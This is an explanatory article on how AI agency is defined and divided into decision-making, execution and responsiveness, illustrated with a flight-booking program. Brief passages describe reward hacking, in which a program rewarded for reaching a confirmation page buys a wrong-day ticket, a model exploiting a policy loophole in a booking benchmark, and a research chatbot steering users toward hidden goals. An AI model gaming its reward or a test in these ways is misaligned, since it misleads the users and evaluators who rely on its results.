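# Agency in AI systems: decision-making, execution and responsiveness

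## What an AI agent is and what acting toward a goal involves

An AI agent is a computer system that acts toward a goal. It takes in information about its surroundings, does something that changes them, and repeats this until the task ends. Self-driving cars, programs that write and test software, and programs that shop online for a person are all agents in this sense. Agency is the capacity to act toward a goal, though philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what else, if anything, it requires.

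AI textbooks use the word "agent" broadly. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from an early edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, applies it to anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A person's sensors and effectors include eyes and hands, a robot's include cameras and motors, and software uses strings of bits for both. *Agents and Environments*, from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, counts a worm, a lamp and a corporation as agents. Recent definitions are narrower. For the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), an expert group collected the features that existing definitions cite most often. The OECD's article on the findings, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools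 to reach specific goals and adapt to changing inputs.

Most of these definitions involve three activities, though they name and divide them differently. Decision-making is selecting one of the available options, using information and some standard of better and worse. Execution is carrying out the selected option through steps that change something outside the system. Responsiveness is changing what one does because of feedback about results or circumstances. This three-part division is a tool of analysis that draws on several overlapping schemes, none of them standard. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), for example, lists seven capacities.

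### A program that books a flight

Suppose a travel program must get its user to a meeting in another city. Arriving on time is worth 600 euros to the user, and arriving late is worth nothing. Flight A costs 300 euros and is on time with probability 0.95. Flight B costs 180 euros and is on time with probability 0.70. To choose between them, the program must weigh a saving of 120 euros against a greater risk of arriving late. It then has to book the flight through a website, which involves finding the flight, selecting the fare, entering the passenger's details, paying, and checking that a reservation exists. The fare may change at checkout, after the program has chosen a flight based on the old price.

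The travel program is the system. Its environment is everything outside it that it can observe or affect, including the airline's website, the payment service and the user. An observation is the information the program receives at a given moment, such as the text of a search page. An action is something the program does that can affect the environment, such as sending a form to a website. *Agents and Environments* lists steering, moving the links of a robot arm and sending a command to a website as examples of actions.

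The goal is the result that the actions are meant to bring about, in this case arriving on time at an acceptable price. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what the system has observed to what it does next. "If the fare at checkout is higher than the fare on the search page, compare the flights again" would be one line of a written policy. Feedback is information the system receives about the results of its earlier actions and can use in later ones. An error message after the program submits a form is feedback. The list of fares that the user pasted into the original request is an observation but not feedback, because it contains no information about the program's actions.

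### The observation-action cycle

These terms fit together in a cycle, for which *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives a standard mathematical form. The book is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical scores that follow its actions. Time runs in steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a number, the reward Rₜ₊₁, and finds itself in a new state, Sₜ₊₁. A run of the cycle therefore leaves a record of this form:

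S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

Two rules generate the record. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment's rule, written in the chapter as p(s′, r | s, a), gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r after the agent takes action a in state s. The travel program's figures of 0.95 and 0.70 are probabilities of this second kind. They are facts about flights, and the program can choose well only if it has reasonably accurate estimates of them.

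The notation assumes that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future, a condition known as the Markov property. A single web page rarely meets this condition. The checkout page shows today's fare for Flight A, but it may not show the earlier fare or the price of Flight B. A program that works from that page alone cannot tell that anything has changed, so it needs a memory of earlier observations.

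A step can be as long or as short as the analyst likes. In the chapter's examples, an action may be applying a voltage to a robot's motor or deciding whether to go to graduate school. "Book Flight A" can likewise count as one action or as a dozen smaller ones. Treated as one action, it looks like pure execution, but each of the smaller actions involves deciding which button or field to use.

The chapter uses reward to define a goal precisely. Its "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. For the travel program, that number could be 600 euros for arriving on time, minus the ticket price. The chapter advises designers to reward the result they want and leave the means open, because a chess program that earns points for taking pieces may take pieces but lose the game. Similarly, a travel program rewarded for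 reaching a confirmation page could score well by quickly buying a ticket for the wrong day. The chapter acknowledges, however, that the framework may not usefully represent every problem of learning to make decisions.

Even a careful test can fail to measure what it was meant to measure. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, reports a case from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic judged its solution better for the user.

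The boundary between an agent and its environment seldom follows the casing of the machine. Under the rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. This usually includes a robot's motors and sensors, as well as the calculation of its reward. The boundary depends on what the agent can control, not on what information it has. The travel program may have exact information about how its user values punctuality, but it cannot raise the 600 euros to make its own performance look better. The chapter allows the boundary to be drawn differently for different purposes, which matters for systems made up of several pieces of software.

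### How a language-model agent works

Many current agents are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. Given the details of the two flights, it can recommend one and give reasons. It can also write a correctly formatted instruction to buy the ticket, but the instruction has no effect until other software acts on it.

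A language-model agent is a large language model that has access to tools and runs repeatedly until a task ends. Tools are functions in ordinary code that search the web, read a file, run a command or submit a form. Software around the model, called the harness, passes it observations and turns its output into tool calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. Some engineers call all or part of this software a "scaffold".

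An agent's short-term memory is the text in the model's context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at one time. Its long-term memory is kept in external storage, and the harness copies the relevant parts back into the window when a later task needs them.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents the loop of one harness. The harness sets up the model's standing instructions and tools, then assembles the conversation so far and calls the model. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation, checks whether the text has grown long enough to need condensing, and repeats the cycle. If the model gives a final answer, the loop ends. According to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, developers commonly add another stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, to keep control of the run.

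In the travel program, the model's first output might be a request to search for flights. The harness runs the search and appends the two fares to the model's input. The next output selects Flight A, and later ones fill in the booking form. When the checkout page shows a higher fare, the harness appends that page too, and the model's next output can take the new price into account. The model need not change between these calls, because the longer text it receives can lead to a different action.

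Researchers differ on whether a model that only answers counts as an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) calls a system without a loop "a generator, not an agent". *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the single answer as a degenerate case of an agent, one that may call its model only once and takes no outside action. The choice of label matters little, because both accounts base the distinction on repeated calls and contact with something outside the model.

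The difference matters when judging whether the system worked. A flight-booking agent may end its run with "Your flight has been booked", but Anthropic's guide defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the model and the harness together. It is sensible to count both as part of the system because the policy depends on both. Hugging Face notes that the same model can behave very differently with other prompts, tools or memory.

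### Three systems with parts missing

Simpler systems have some of these components without the others. The first is a recommender, which receives the two flights and the user's valuation, ranks the flights and displays the better one. It makes a decision but cannot book. Displaying a result is strictly an action, since it changes what is on a screen, but a person still has to buy the ticket. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's book, nevertheless counts an advice-giving computer as an agent when it is coupled with a human who supplies the perceptions and carries out the task. Chai and Railton describe smart glasses that work this way. The glasses give instructions, the wearer does the physical work, and the next instruction depends on how that went.

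A booking script, by contrast, receives a flight number, a passenger's name and a card number, and fills in the website's forms in a fixed order. The user has already made the decision. The script pays the higher price if the fare rises at checkout and the programmer wrote no check for this, and it fails if an unfamiliar page appears. Many commercial systems fall between this script and the travel program. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths that a programmer set in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A workflow can still involve more decision-making than the script does, for instance when a model sorts customers' questions by type.

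A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. Switching the heating is a form of execution, and the thermostat uses feedback because each reading partly reflects what the heating has just done. But it has one fixed response to each reading, so it has no options to compare and no standard for ranking them. Whether it is still an agent is contested.

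### Agency and its neighbours

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without outside direction. It can vary while the three components stay the same. For example, the travel program could ask its user to approve each payment or pay without asking. Chai and Railton describe intelligence as flexible problem-solving across many kinds of problem and environment. It concerns how well and how widely a system copes, so a robot vacuum cleaner can pursue a goal with little intelligence. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves praise or blame. Calling the travel program an agent does not settle whether the program, its developer or its user is to blame for a missed meeting.

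The three components need not correspond to three separate parts of a system. In *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), the model breaks down goals, selects actions, interprets feedback and determines when to revise, while the harness supplies the tools, stores the state and limits what the actions can do. The model therefore does most of the deciding and adjusting, and it also begins execution by writing the tool calls. The harness may do some adjusting too. *What makes a harness a harness* includes, among the parts of a harness, ordinary code that repeats a step after a temporary failure. When the travel program's model receives the new fare and outputs a request to search again, that one output is a response to feedback, a new decision and the first step in carrying it out.

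## How researchers divide agency into components

In the 1990s, as interest in software agents grew, many researchers explained how an agent differs from an ordinary program by listing an agent's properties. Later researchers wrote new lists to help people design AI systems, regulate them or study how users experience them. The lists overlap, but several have no separate entry for decision-making, others leave execution implicit, and "autonomy" has at least three meanings across them.

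### Definitions from the 1990s

Russell and Norvig's definition mentions sensing and acting but not goals or choice. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that it is too broad, because every program is an agent if its environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output. They compared ten existing definitions. They suspected that each came from the examples its author had in mind, and admitted that this was true of their own.

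Their definition requires an autonomous agent to be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time, pursue its own agenda, and act in ways that can affect what it senses later. The agenda may come from a designer. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request does not qualify for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as the user types might. A robot that has only visual sensors is not an agent in a dark room, because whether something is an agent depends on its environment.

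A thermostat counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition. They accepted this as the kind of strange result that definitions give in extreme cases. It is harder to reconcile with their own list of properties, in which every agent is "goal-oriented", meaning that it does not simply act in response to its environment, since a thermostat only responds.

The condition about later sensing comes closest to responsiveness, because it requires the system's actions to affect what it later observes. This scheme does not require the system to learn from those observations or to act without a script. An earlier taxonomy by Brustoloni, which Franklin and Graesser describe, distinguishes more sharply between types of agents. Regulation agents react to each input without planning or learning, planning agents plan, and adaptive agents both plan and learn.

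In their survey *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) proposed a "weak notion" of agency with four properties: autonomy (operating without direct human intervention), social ability (communicating with other agents), reactivity (responding in good time to changes in the environment) and pro-activeness (taking the initiative toward a goal). Their stronger notion adds concepts that people usually apply to humans, such as belief and intention, which raises philosophical questions about what agency requires.

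Reactivity and pro-activeness are hard to distinguish in practice. The travel program is reactive when it rebooks after a cancellation. It seems pro-active when it searches for flights because a meeting has appeared in the user's calendar, but the calendar entry is also a change in the environment, so the search could count as reactive too.

### Changing state and changing the rules

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argued that software could be a moral agent without having free will or mental states, so they needed criteria for agency that didn't depend on either. They chose interactivity (changing state in response to a stimulus), autonomy (changing state without a stimulus) and adaptability (changing the rules by which the state changes). They gave no separate criterion for choosing among options or for carrying out a choice.

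The scheme usefully distinguishes two kinds of adjusting, changing a state and changing a rule. An ordinary thermostat changes its state when it switches off in a warm room. A thermostat that learned to switch off early because the radiators stay hot for another twenty minutes would change its rule.

Floridi and Sanders hold that a system meets these criteria only at a given "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features someone chooses to describe it by. Suppose a user sends the travel program the same request on Monday and Tuesday and receives Flight A, then Flight B. Someone who records only requests and recommendations will conclude that the program's rule has changed, so at that level the program is adaptable. An engineer who also records the fares may find that the program applied one fixed rule to new prices, which would make it merely interactive at the engineer's level.

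The approach has critics. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to distinguish computers from human moral agents. It also raises the question of whether a program could alter itself so much that its designer would no longer be responsible for what it did.

### Three conditions that come in grades

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions for "functional agency". The system must use information from its environment to generate actions toward an objective. It must have an outcome model, which represents which actions lead to which results. It must also adapt its behaviour when the relationship between actions and outcomes changes, so as to maintain or improve its performance.

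Miehling and colleagues adopted this idea from Kenton and colleagues, who define agents causally as systems that would change their policy if they knew that their decisions affected the world differently. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an ordinary thermostat would keep switching it on as the room grew colder. Miehling and colleagues therefore exclude thermostats, which Franklin and Graesser had counted as agents.

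Each condition has grades:

- Action generation is reactive when it depends only on the current observation, stateful when it uses a summary of the system's situation, and epistemic when it draws on flexible, abstract knowledge.
- An outcome model may contain associations, the effects of interventions, or counterfactuals. "Travellers on Flight B are often late" is an association. "Booking Flight B gives this traveller a 30 per cent chance of arriving late" describes an intervention. "She would have been on time if she had taken Flight A" is a counterfactual.
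- Adaptation is contextual when behaviour varies with circumstances, parametric when the system updates the function that links states to actions, and reflective when it reasons about how to change that function.

Miehling and colleagues apply these grades to five examples. A thermostat is reactive, with no outcome model and no adaptation. An autonomous car is stateful, models the effects of steering and braking, and adapts contextually to road conditions. A robotic gripper gets the same grades as the car for action generation and outcome modelling, but it adapts parametrically because it updates how it grasps after successes and failures. A large language model is stateful and adapts contextually, but its outcome model contains only associations between prompts and responses. A human gets the highest grade in every column.

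The entry for the language model is debatable. Chai and Railton think such models can support simulations in answer to "what if?" questions, although they consider this ability still relatively shallow. Calling the model adaptive also raises the problem of levels again, since a longer conversation can change its answers without changing the model. In that case, its use of past context separates it from the thermostat.

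Miehling and colleagues do not make execution a separate condition. A language model without tools gets a grade for action generation because it generates responses, whether or not those responses change anything outside it. They cover such effects elsewhere, when they discuss the tools through which an agent affects its environment. They argue more broadly that a system of simple agents, people and tools can have abilities that its parts lack, so grading a model alone may underestimate the system built around it.

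### Choosing and doing in studies of people

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, separate choosing from doing more clearly. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers from 1990 to 2022 on the agency and autonomy of people. Only 58 of the papers explicitly defined either term. The review distinguished execution, a person's direct causal involvement in a task, from decision, the exercise of choice about it. It found execution in 122 papers and decision in 99, so at least 60 papers dealt with both. Bennett coded all the papers and a colleague independently coded 13 of them, so the counts rest largely on one reader's judgment.

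Researchers can study decision-making and execution separately. Some studies asked whether people felt they had caused an event by pressing a button, with no choice involved. By contrast, 36 papers focused on decisions, such as giving consent, and paid little or no attention to execution.

In two papers in the review, researchers examined multiplayer games in which one player gave directions and another carried them out. Across the two games, researchers and players associated agency with both roles. Researchers studying one game wrote that agency had passed to the player in charge but had also grown for the player who acted, because that player could visibly affect the game world. In the other game, players who gave orders wanted to do more of the action themselves, including shooting the monsters.

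This split has no separate category for adjusting, but several papers in the review linked the loss of execution to a loss of flexibility and adaptation, both in assisted communication and in the use of intelligent technologies. One plausible reason is that people who no longer perform the steps have fewer chances to notice and correct problems.

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) used the split in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, a study of conversations between people and a chatbot. They divide agency into intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation. Intention is forming the goals and plans that guide action, and it draws partly on the decision half of Bennett and colleagues' distinction. Execution is carrying out those intentions, and adaptation is adjusting the intentions and their execution in response to feedback and context. Delimitation is setting or recognising the limits of what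 one may do. For the travel program, a rule against spending more than 400 euros without asking would be a delimitation, because it restricts the program's options without choosing among them.

Each of the four can belong to the person, to the AI or to both together. Yun and colleagues tested this grid with 22 adults, who talked for a month with "Day", a chatbot the researchers had built. The participants did not know at first that Day had a goal for each conversation. After about 75 hours of conversation in total, the researchers interviewed them and gradually revealed Day's instructions and strategies.

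The researchers concluded that control shifted from turn to turn, as participants set boundaries and the chatbot, Day, steered the conversation. When Day persisted with a topic, participants tended to think it was doing so intentionally and sometimes felt pushed. When it changed the subject, they felt it was deliberately taking over. Learning about the hidden strategies made some participants feel more in control, while others became disenchanted.

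This evidence concerns the agency that a small group of people perceived in one specially designed chatbot. The steering that participants noticed came at least partly from the researchers' instructions, so the study cannot show that Day formed its own intentions. Yun and colleagues describe intention in AI as simulated.

### Capacities, dimensions and profiles

*Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) summarises two accounts from 2023 that treated the agency of AI systems as a matter of degree. According to Chan and colleagues, agentic systems differ from ordinary software in that they rely on goals rather than specified operations, need less human mediation and plan over longer periods. Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI used "agenticness" for a quantity that rises with the complexity of the goals and environments a system can handle, its adaptability and its independence from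 supervision.

Chai and Railton replace the single quantity with a profile. Their seven capacities are:

1. representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours available to it;
2. having goals and directing resources toward them;
3. assigning expected values to the available behaviours;
4. selecting and initiating a behaviour;
5. planning and self-monitoring, which includes carrying out sequences of actions;
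6. learning from differences between what the system expected and what happened;
7. exercising these capacities without outside control.

Each capacity comes in degrees, and a system's profile is its position on all seven. A sponge larva's profile is low because it cannot plan, but it can swim toward light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is an agent, provided one keeps the limits of its profile in mind. They treat the capacities as a combination because together they let a system pursue a goal over time and in different circumstances.

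The list divides choosing into small steps. It places expected values before selection, so a tester could ask whether the travel program misjudged the flights or judged them correctly and then picked the wrong one. The list gives less attention to execution, which begins in the fourth capacity, with initiation, and continues in the fifth alongside planning.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven earlier definitions and identified four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each has levels from 0 to 5. They adapted the autonomy scale from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. A system with constrained powers over physical objects scores 3, the same as one with greater powers that works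 through human intermediaries. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals a system must arrange and the trade-offs among them. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle.

A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and 2 on generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model tested with tools, scores 3 on autonomy, efficacy and generality, and 4 on goal complexity. Neither has more agency overall, and giving the language model new tools or memory would change the comparison.

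The scores involve a good deal of judgment. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, scores 2 on goal complexity, and ChatGPT-3.5 scores 3. AlphaGo scores lower because it pursues a single goal, even though it had to cope with an enormous number of possible sequences of moves, so the dimension does not measure skill in choosing. Level 3 also requires an agent to break a complex goal into subgoals, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say ChatGPT-3.5 could not do this once goals became sufficiently complex.

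### Minimum requirements and degrees

Schemes that grade agency by degree still need a minimum standard to exclude anything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that an entity is not an agent if it has no goal or cannot influence its environment. Miehling and colleagues likewise require a system to meet all three of their conditions, and they grade the systems that do.

Ferreira (2026), of the company Wyrde AI, argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that an agent needs at least some perception, intent, appraisal of what matters in the situation, constraint and feedback. Above that minimum, agency comes in degrees. He argues that agency depends on how these elements organise behaviour over time and is not a sum of components, because a system may have a model, memory, tools and a planner and still take no account of when its information matters.

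Ferreira gives the example of a personal assistant that receives three signals in quick succession: a critical warning from a system at work, family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. The assistant must decide which to raise, which to hold back and whether to interrupt at all. He calls this the activation problem. The assistant's options can include waiting or doing nothing, which a test of how well a system completes an assigned task would miss.

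The argument against adding up components is persuasive up to a point, but the paper's own minimum requirements for agency are still a list with a test for each item. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so the choice of five elements remains a proposal.

### The schemes side by side

In the table, "choosing" means decision-making, "carrying out" means execution, and "adjusting" means responsiveness. The placements are approximate because most of the researchers divided agency along other lines.

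| Scheme | Choosing | Carrying out | Adjusting | Merged, omitted or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Omitted | Acting through effectors | Sensing only | Omits goals |
| Franklin and Graesser | Implied by pursuing an agenda | Acting on the environment | Actions can affect later sensing; learning is optional | Adds persistence over time |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Partly in pro-activeness | Taken for granted | Reactivity | Adds autonomy and social ability |
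| Floridi and Sanders | Omitted | No separate criterion | Interactivity and adaptability | Splits adjusting; adds autonomy |
| Chan and colleagues | Partly in long-term planning | Acting with less human mediation | No separate entry | Adds goal-directedness |
| Shavit and colleagues | No separate entry | Independent execution | Adaptability | Adds complexity of goals and environments |
| Bennett and colleagues | Decision | Execution | No separate category | Adds the person's identity and values |
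| Yun and colleagues | Intention | Execution | Adaptation | Merges choosing with goal-setting; adds delimitation |
| Miehling and colleagues | Action generation, using the outcome model | Merged into action generation | Adaptation | Makes the outcome model a separate condition |
| Chai and Railton | Expectation, decision-making and part of planning | Partly in decision-making and planning | Learning and self-monitoring | Adds representation, goals and autonomy |
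| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Partly in goal complexity | Efficacy | Partly in goal complexity | Adds autonomy and generality |
| Ferreira | Intent and appraisal | Treated as the resulting behaviour | Feedback | Adds perception and constraint |

Only the two schemes from human-computer interaction list choosing an action and carrying it out as separate components. People who study shared control have reason to separate them, since one person may direct while another person or a machine acts. Someone designing a single program can more easily treat both as "action".

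Purpose explains other differences too. Miehling and colleagues want to help people design effective systems, so they look for abilities that a system might lack. They grade the robotic gripper as high as or higher than the autonomous car in every column. That ranking would not help a regulator much, because a car is more likely to kill someone than a gripper on a workbench. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy dimension captures this difference. They propose that systems with restricted autonomy may need only periodic review, while highly autonomous ones may need continuous monitoring and a means of override. Adjusting matters to them mainly because it is one of the things that make a system's goals hard to check.

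Yun and colleagues study what users notice, so they count a chatbot's insistence on a topic as data even if a line in its instructions caused it. Benthall and Clark define agentic AI for a commercial purpose, as a way of delivering software that performs several steps of work within a business. By that definition, a robot that explored the deep sea alone and adapted to what it found would not be agentic AI. The definition helps a company understand what it is buying, but it separates systems by where people use them and gives little information about how they work.

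Comparing schemes by the names of their components is risky because the same name can have different meanings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "autonomy" to mean freedom from outside direction, while Floridi and Sanders use it to mean changing state without a stimulus. A travel program that buys tickets without asking has a high degree of autonomy in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense, even if it never acts without a request. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in choosing the means to a given goal from autonomy in setting the goal, and require only the first kind.

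### Where planning belongs

Comparing how the schemes treat planning, or working out a sequence of steps before taking them, helps show whether they differ in more than wording. Yun and colleagues include plans in intention, which makes them part of choosing. Chai and Railton list planning separately from decision-making and define it as both formulating sequences of actions and carrying them out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place it under goal complexity, in a hierarchy that runs from broad goals down to executable actions. Franklin and Graesser treat it as optional.

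Suppose the user has chosen Flight A and also needs a hotel. The travel program can book either the flight or the hotel first. Comparing the two orders and choosing one is decision-making, because nothing outside the program has changed yet. From the user's perspective, however, the important choice has already been made, and everything the program does now, including its planning, helps carry it out. Researchers therefore disagree partly because they are looking at the decisions of different people or systems, and planning can correctly be classed as either decision-making or execution.

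The distinction between choosing and carrying out still matters when something goes wrong. If the program plans to pay for the hotel first and the flight then sells out, it has chosen a poor order. The plan is sound but the execution fails if the program plans to secure the flight first and then submits the hotel form by mistake. Chai and Railton's fifth capacity covers both errors and self-monitoring. For diagnosis, it is better to divide that capacity, putting forming a plan under choosing, performing its steps under carrying out, and checking progress under adjusting.

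This division is easiest to apply when a system writes out its plan before acting. A language-model agent that selects one tool call at a time may never produce a complete plan, so an observer has to assess each choice separately. Measures based on finished tasks do not help much to separate planning from execution. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from the length of the tasks that a system can reliably complete, compared with what people need for similar tasks. On this measure, a system that plans well but fills in forms badly could get the same low score as one that fills in forms perfectly but in the wrong order.

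## Decision-making: choosing among options

When the travel program books the wrong flight, the error may be in any of four parts of its decision. The set of options may not have included the best flight. The program's beliefs about the situation may have been wrong, for example if it overestimated how often a flight arrives on time. It may have assigned the wrong values to the possible outcomes, for example by misjudging how much punctuality matters to the user. Or all of these may have been right, but the rule that turns them into a selection still picked the wrong flight.

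*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the decisions of language-model agents in a similar way, into a belief about the current state, preferences over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. The paper points out that faults in different parts can produce the same behaviour but need different repairs. For example, better data on delays will not help a program that already has good data and ignores it.

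### Expected value

A rational agent, in the sense that Benthall and Clark take from earlier AI research, acts to achieve the best expected outcome. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EV(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × V(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the system takes action a, and V(o) is the value of that outcome. For the travel program, V is what the arrival is worth minus the price of the ticket:

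Flight A: 0.95 × (600 − 300) + 0.05 × (0 − 300) = 285 − 15 = 270 euros

Flight B: 0.70 × (600 − 180) + 0.30 × (0 − 180) = 294 − 54 = 240 euros

Flight A is better by only 30 euros, and a modest change in either the beliefs or the values would reverse the ranking. If Flight B were on time with probability 0.80, its expected value would be 300 euros. If arriving on time were worth only 400 euros to the user, Flight A would be worth 80 euros and Flight B 100. The calculation also ignores anything outside the option set, such as a convenient train that the program never searched for.

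Maximising expected value is only one possible selection rule. A cautious program could take the flight most likely to be on time, whatever it costs. Another could accept the first flight worth more than 200 euros, so its choice would depend on the order of the search results. Some systems select at random but favour better options. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how strongly value affects the choice. With β at 0.05 per euro, the program would pick Flight A about 82 per cent of the time. The rest of the time it would pick Flight B, even with no error in its beliefs or values.

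### What a system computes when it selects

A fixed reactive rule, such as "If Flight A is on sale, book it", goes straight from an observation to an action. A program following the rule computes no expected values, although the programmer may have computed them when writing the rule.

Other systems learn action values. They hold a number for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow, and they pick the action with the highest number. Exact action values satisfy a version of the Bellman equation, which Benthall and Clark describe as the mathematical backbone of both economic optimisation and modern reinforcement learning:

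Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) × [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The reward r comes immediately, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Since Q already includes those later rewards, the system can select an action without predicting what will happen next.

When a planner has to choose, it uses an outcome model to predict where each action leads, assigns each result a value, and compares the values. The expected-value calculation for the two flights is planning in its simplest form.

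If the fare for Flight A rises to 340 euros at checkout, its expected value falls to 230, but the reactive rule still books it. A system with learned values may adjust if its state includes the fare and it has encountered similar fares before. Otherwise it keeps using the old value of 270 until enough bad outcomes correct it. The planner subtracts the new fare and switches to Flight B. Planning takes more computation at each choice, and the quality of the choice depends on the accuracy of the planner's outcome model.

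Looking ahead matters most when an attractive first step leads somewhere bad. A cheap first leg may take the traveller to an airport with no onward flight that day. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that language models fall into such traps because step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy, one that takes the action with the best immediate score:

π(s) = argmaxₐ r̂(s, a, T(s, a))

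T(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s, and r̂ is the score for that single step. A greedy policy always picks the action with the highest step-wise score. For any amount of reward, there is provably an environment in which the greedy policy earns nothing and another policy earns at least that amount. Beam search, which keeps several partial routes in play, does not remove the problem, because the best route may score too poorly at the first step to be kept.

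Wang and colleagues also had a model, LLaMA 3.1 8B by default, answer questions by following links through a database of facts. As questions required more links, accuracy fell quickly under greedy selection and more slowly when the system simulated a few steps ahead. When the researchers forced a correct first step, all the strategies did equally well, so the first choice accounted for most of the difference between them.

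The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns scores that need not be related to long-term results. A system with exact action values could act optimally by always picking the highest one, since each value includes future rewards. It is also debatable whether written reasoning is greedy in this sense, since a model can write "there is no onward flight from here" before it buys the first ticket.

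### When selecting counts as choosing

Every system described so far selects an output, but calling that selection a choice suggests that the system picked the option for a reason. *Discovering Agents* (2022), the source of the causal definition that Miehling and colleagues adopted, describes agents as systems whose outputs are "moved by reasons", a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Other systems may produce the best output by accident, as when a script that always books the first flight in the list happens to book the right one.

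An experimenter can test this by telling the travel program that Flight B now has a 0.90 probability of being on time, which raises its expected value to 360 euros. If the program switches to Flight B, its selection depended on the chance of arriving on time, whereas booking Flight A anyway means that something else determined the selection. A system with learned values may keep its old selection at first and change after a few hundred more trips, so the result depends on how long the experimenter waits.

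Donald Davidson's essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) gives the best-known philosophical account of acting for a reason. On this account, the person must have a pro-attitude, such as a desire, toward actions of a certain kind and believe that this action is of that kind, and the attitude and belief must together cause the action. Davidson required causation because people can have one reason for doing something but do it for another. A traveller may want both to arrive on time and to earn air miles, and Flight A may offer both, but her reason for booking it is only the desire that led her to do so.

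Davidson himself later showed with an example that causation is not enough. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause the movement, but he does not choose to let go. The belief and desire have to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

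The travel program stores a probability of 0.95 and a valuation of 600 euros, and uses both to calculate what to book. Anyone who identifies beliefs and desires by their function can call these numbers a simple belief and a simple pro-attitude. Davidson himself set a much higher standard, arguing in later essays that only a creature able to interpret the speech of others has beliefs.

Patrick Butlin takes a more permissive position in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024). He argues that reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. In his view, those that use a model of the environment to search forward can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. In the flight example, a system with learned values books Flight A because the number attached to it is higher, and it need not represent arriving on time. A planner books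 Flight A because its model connects that flight with arriving on time, and it values arriving on time. This is much closer to Davidson's combination of belief and pro-attitude. Someone could still object that a reward is just a number supplied by a designer, and that wanting something involves more.

### Tokens and actions

Language models add a complication because they select both tokens and options in a task. A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and software samples one. Few of these selections are decisions about the task. In the output "Book Flight A", for example, only "A" depends on which flight the program picks.

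An action appears only when other software reads the text. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had models write out their reasoning and then name an action in a set format. Software searched the output for that format and executed the action it found, or a random action if it found none. Leaving aside the random fallback, the probability that the system takes action a in context c is

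P(a | c) = Σ π(z | c), summed over every text z from which the software extracts a

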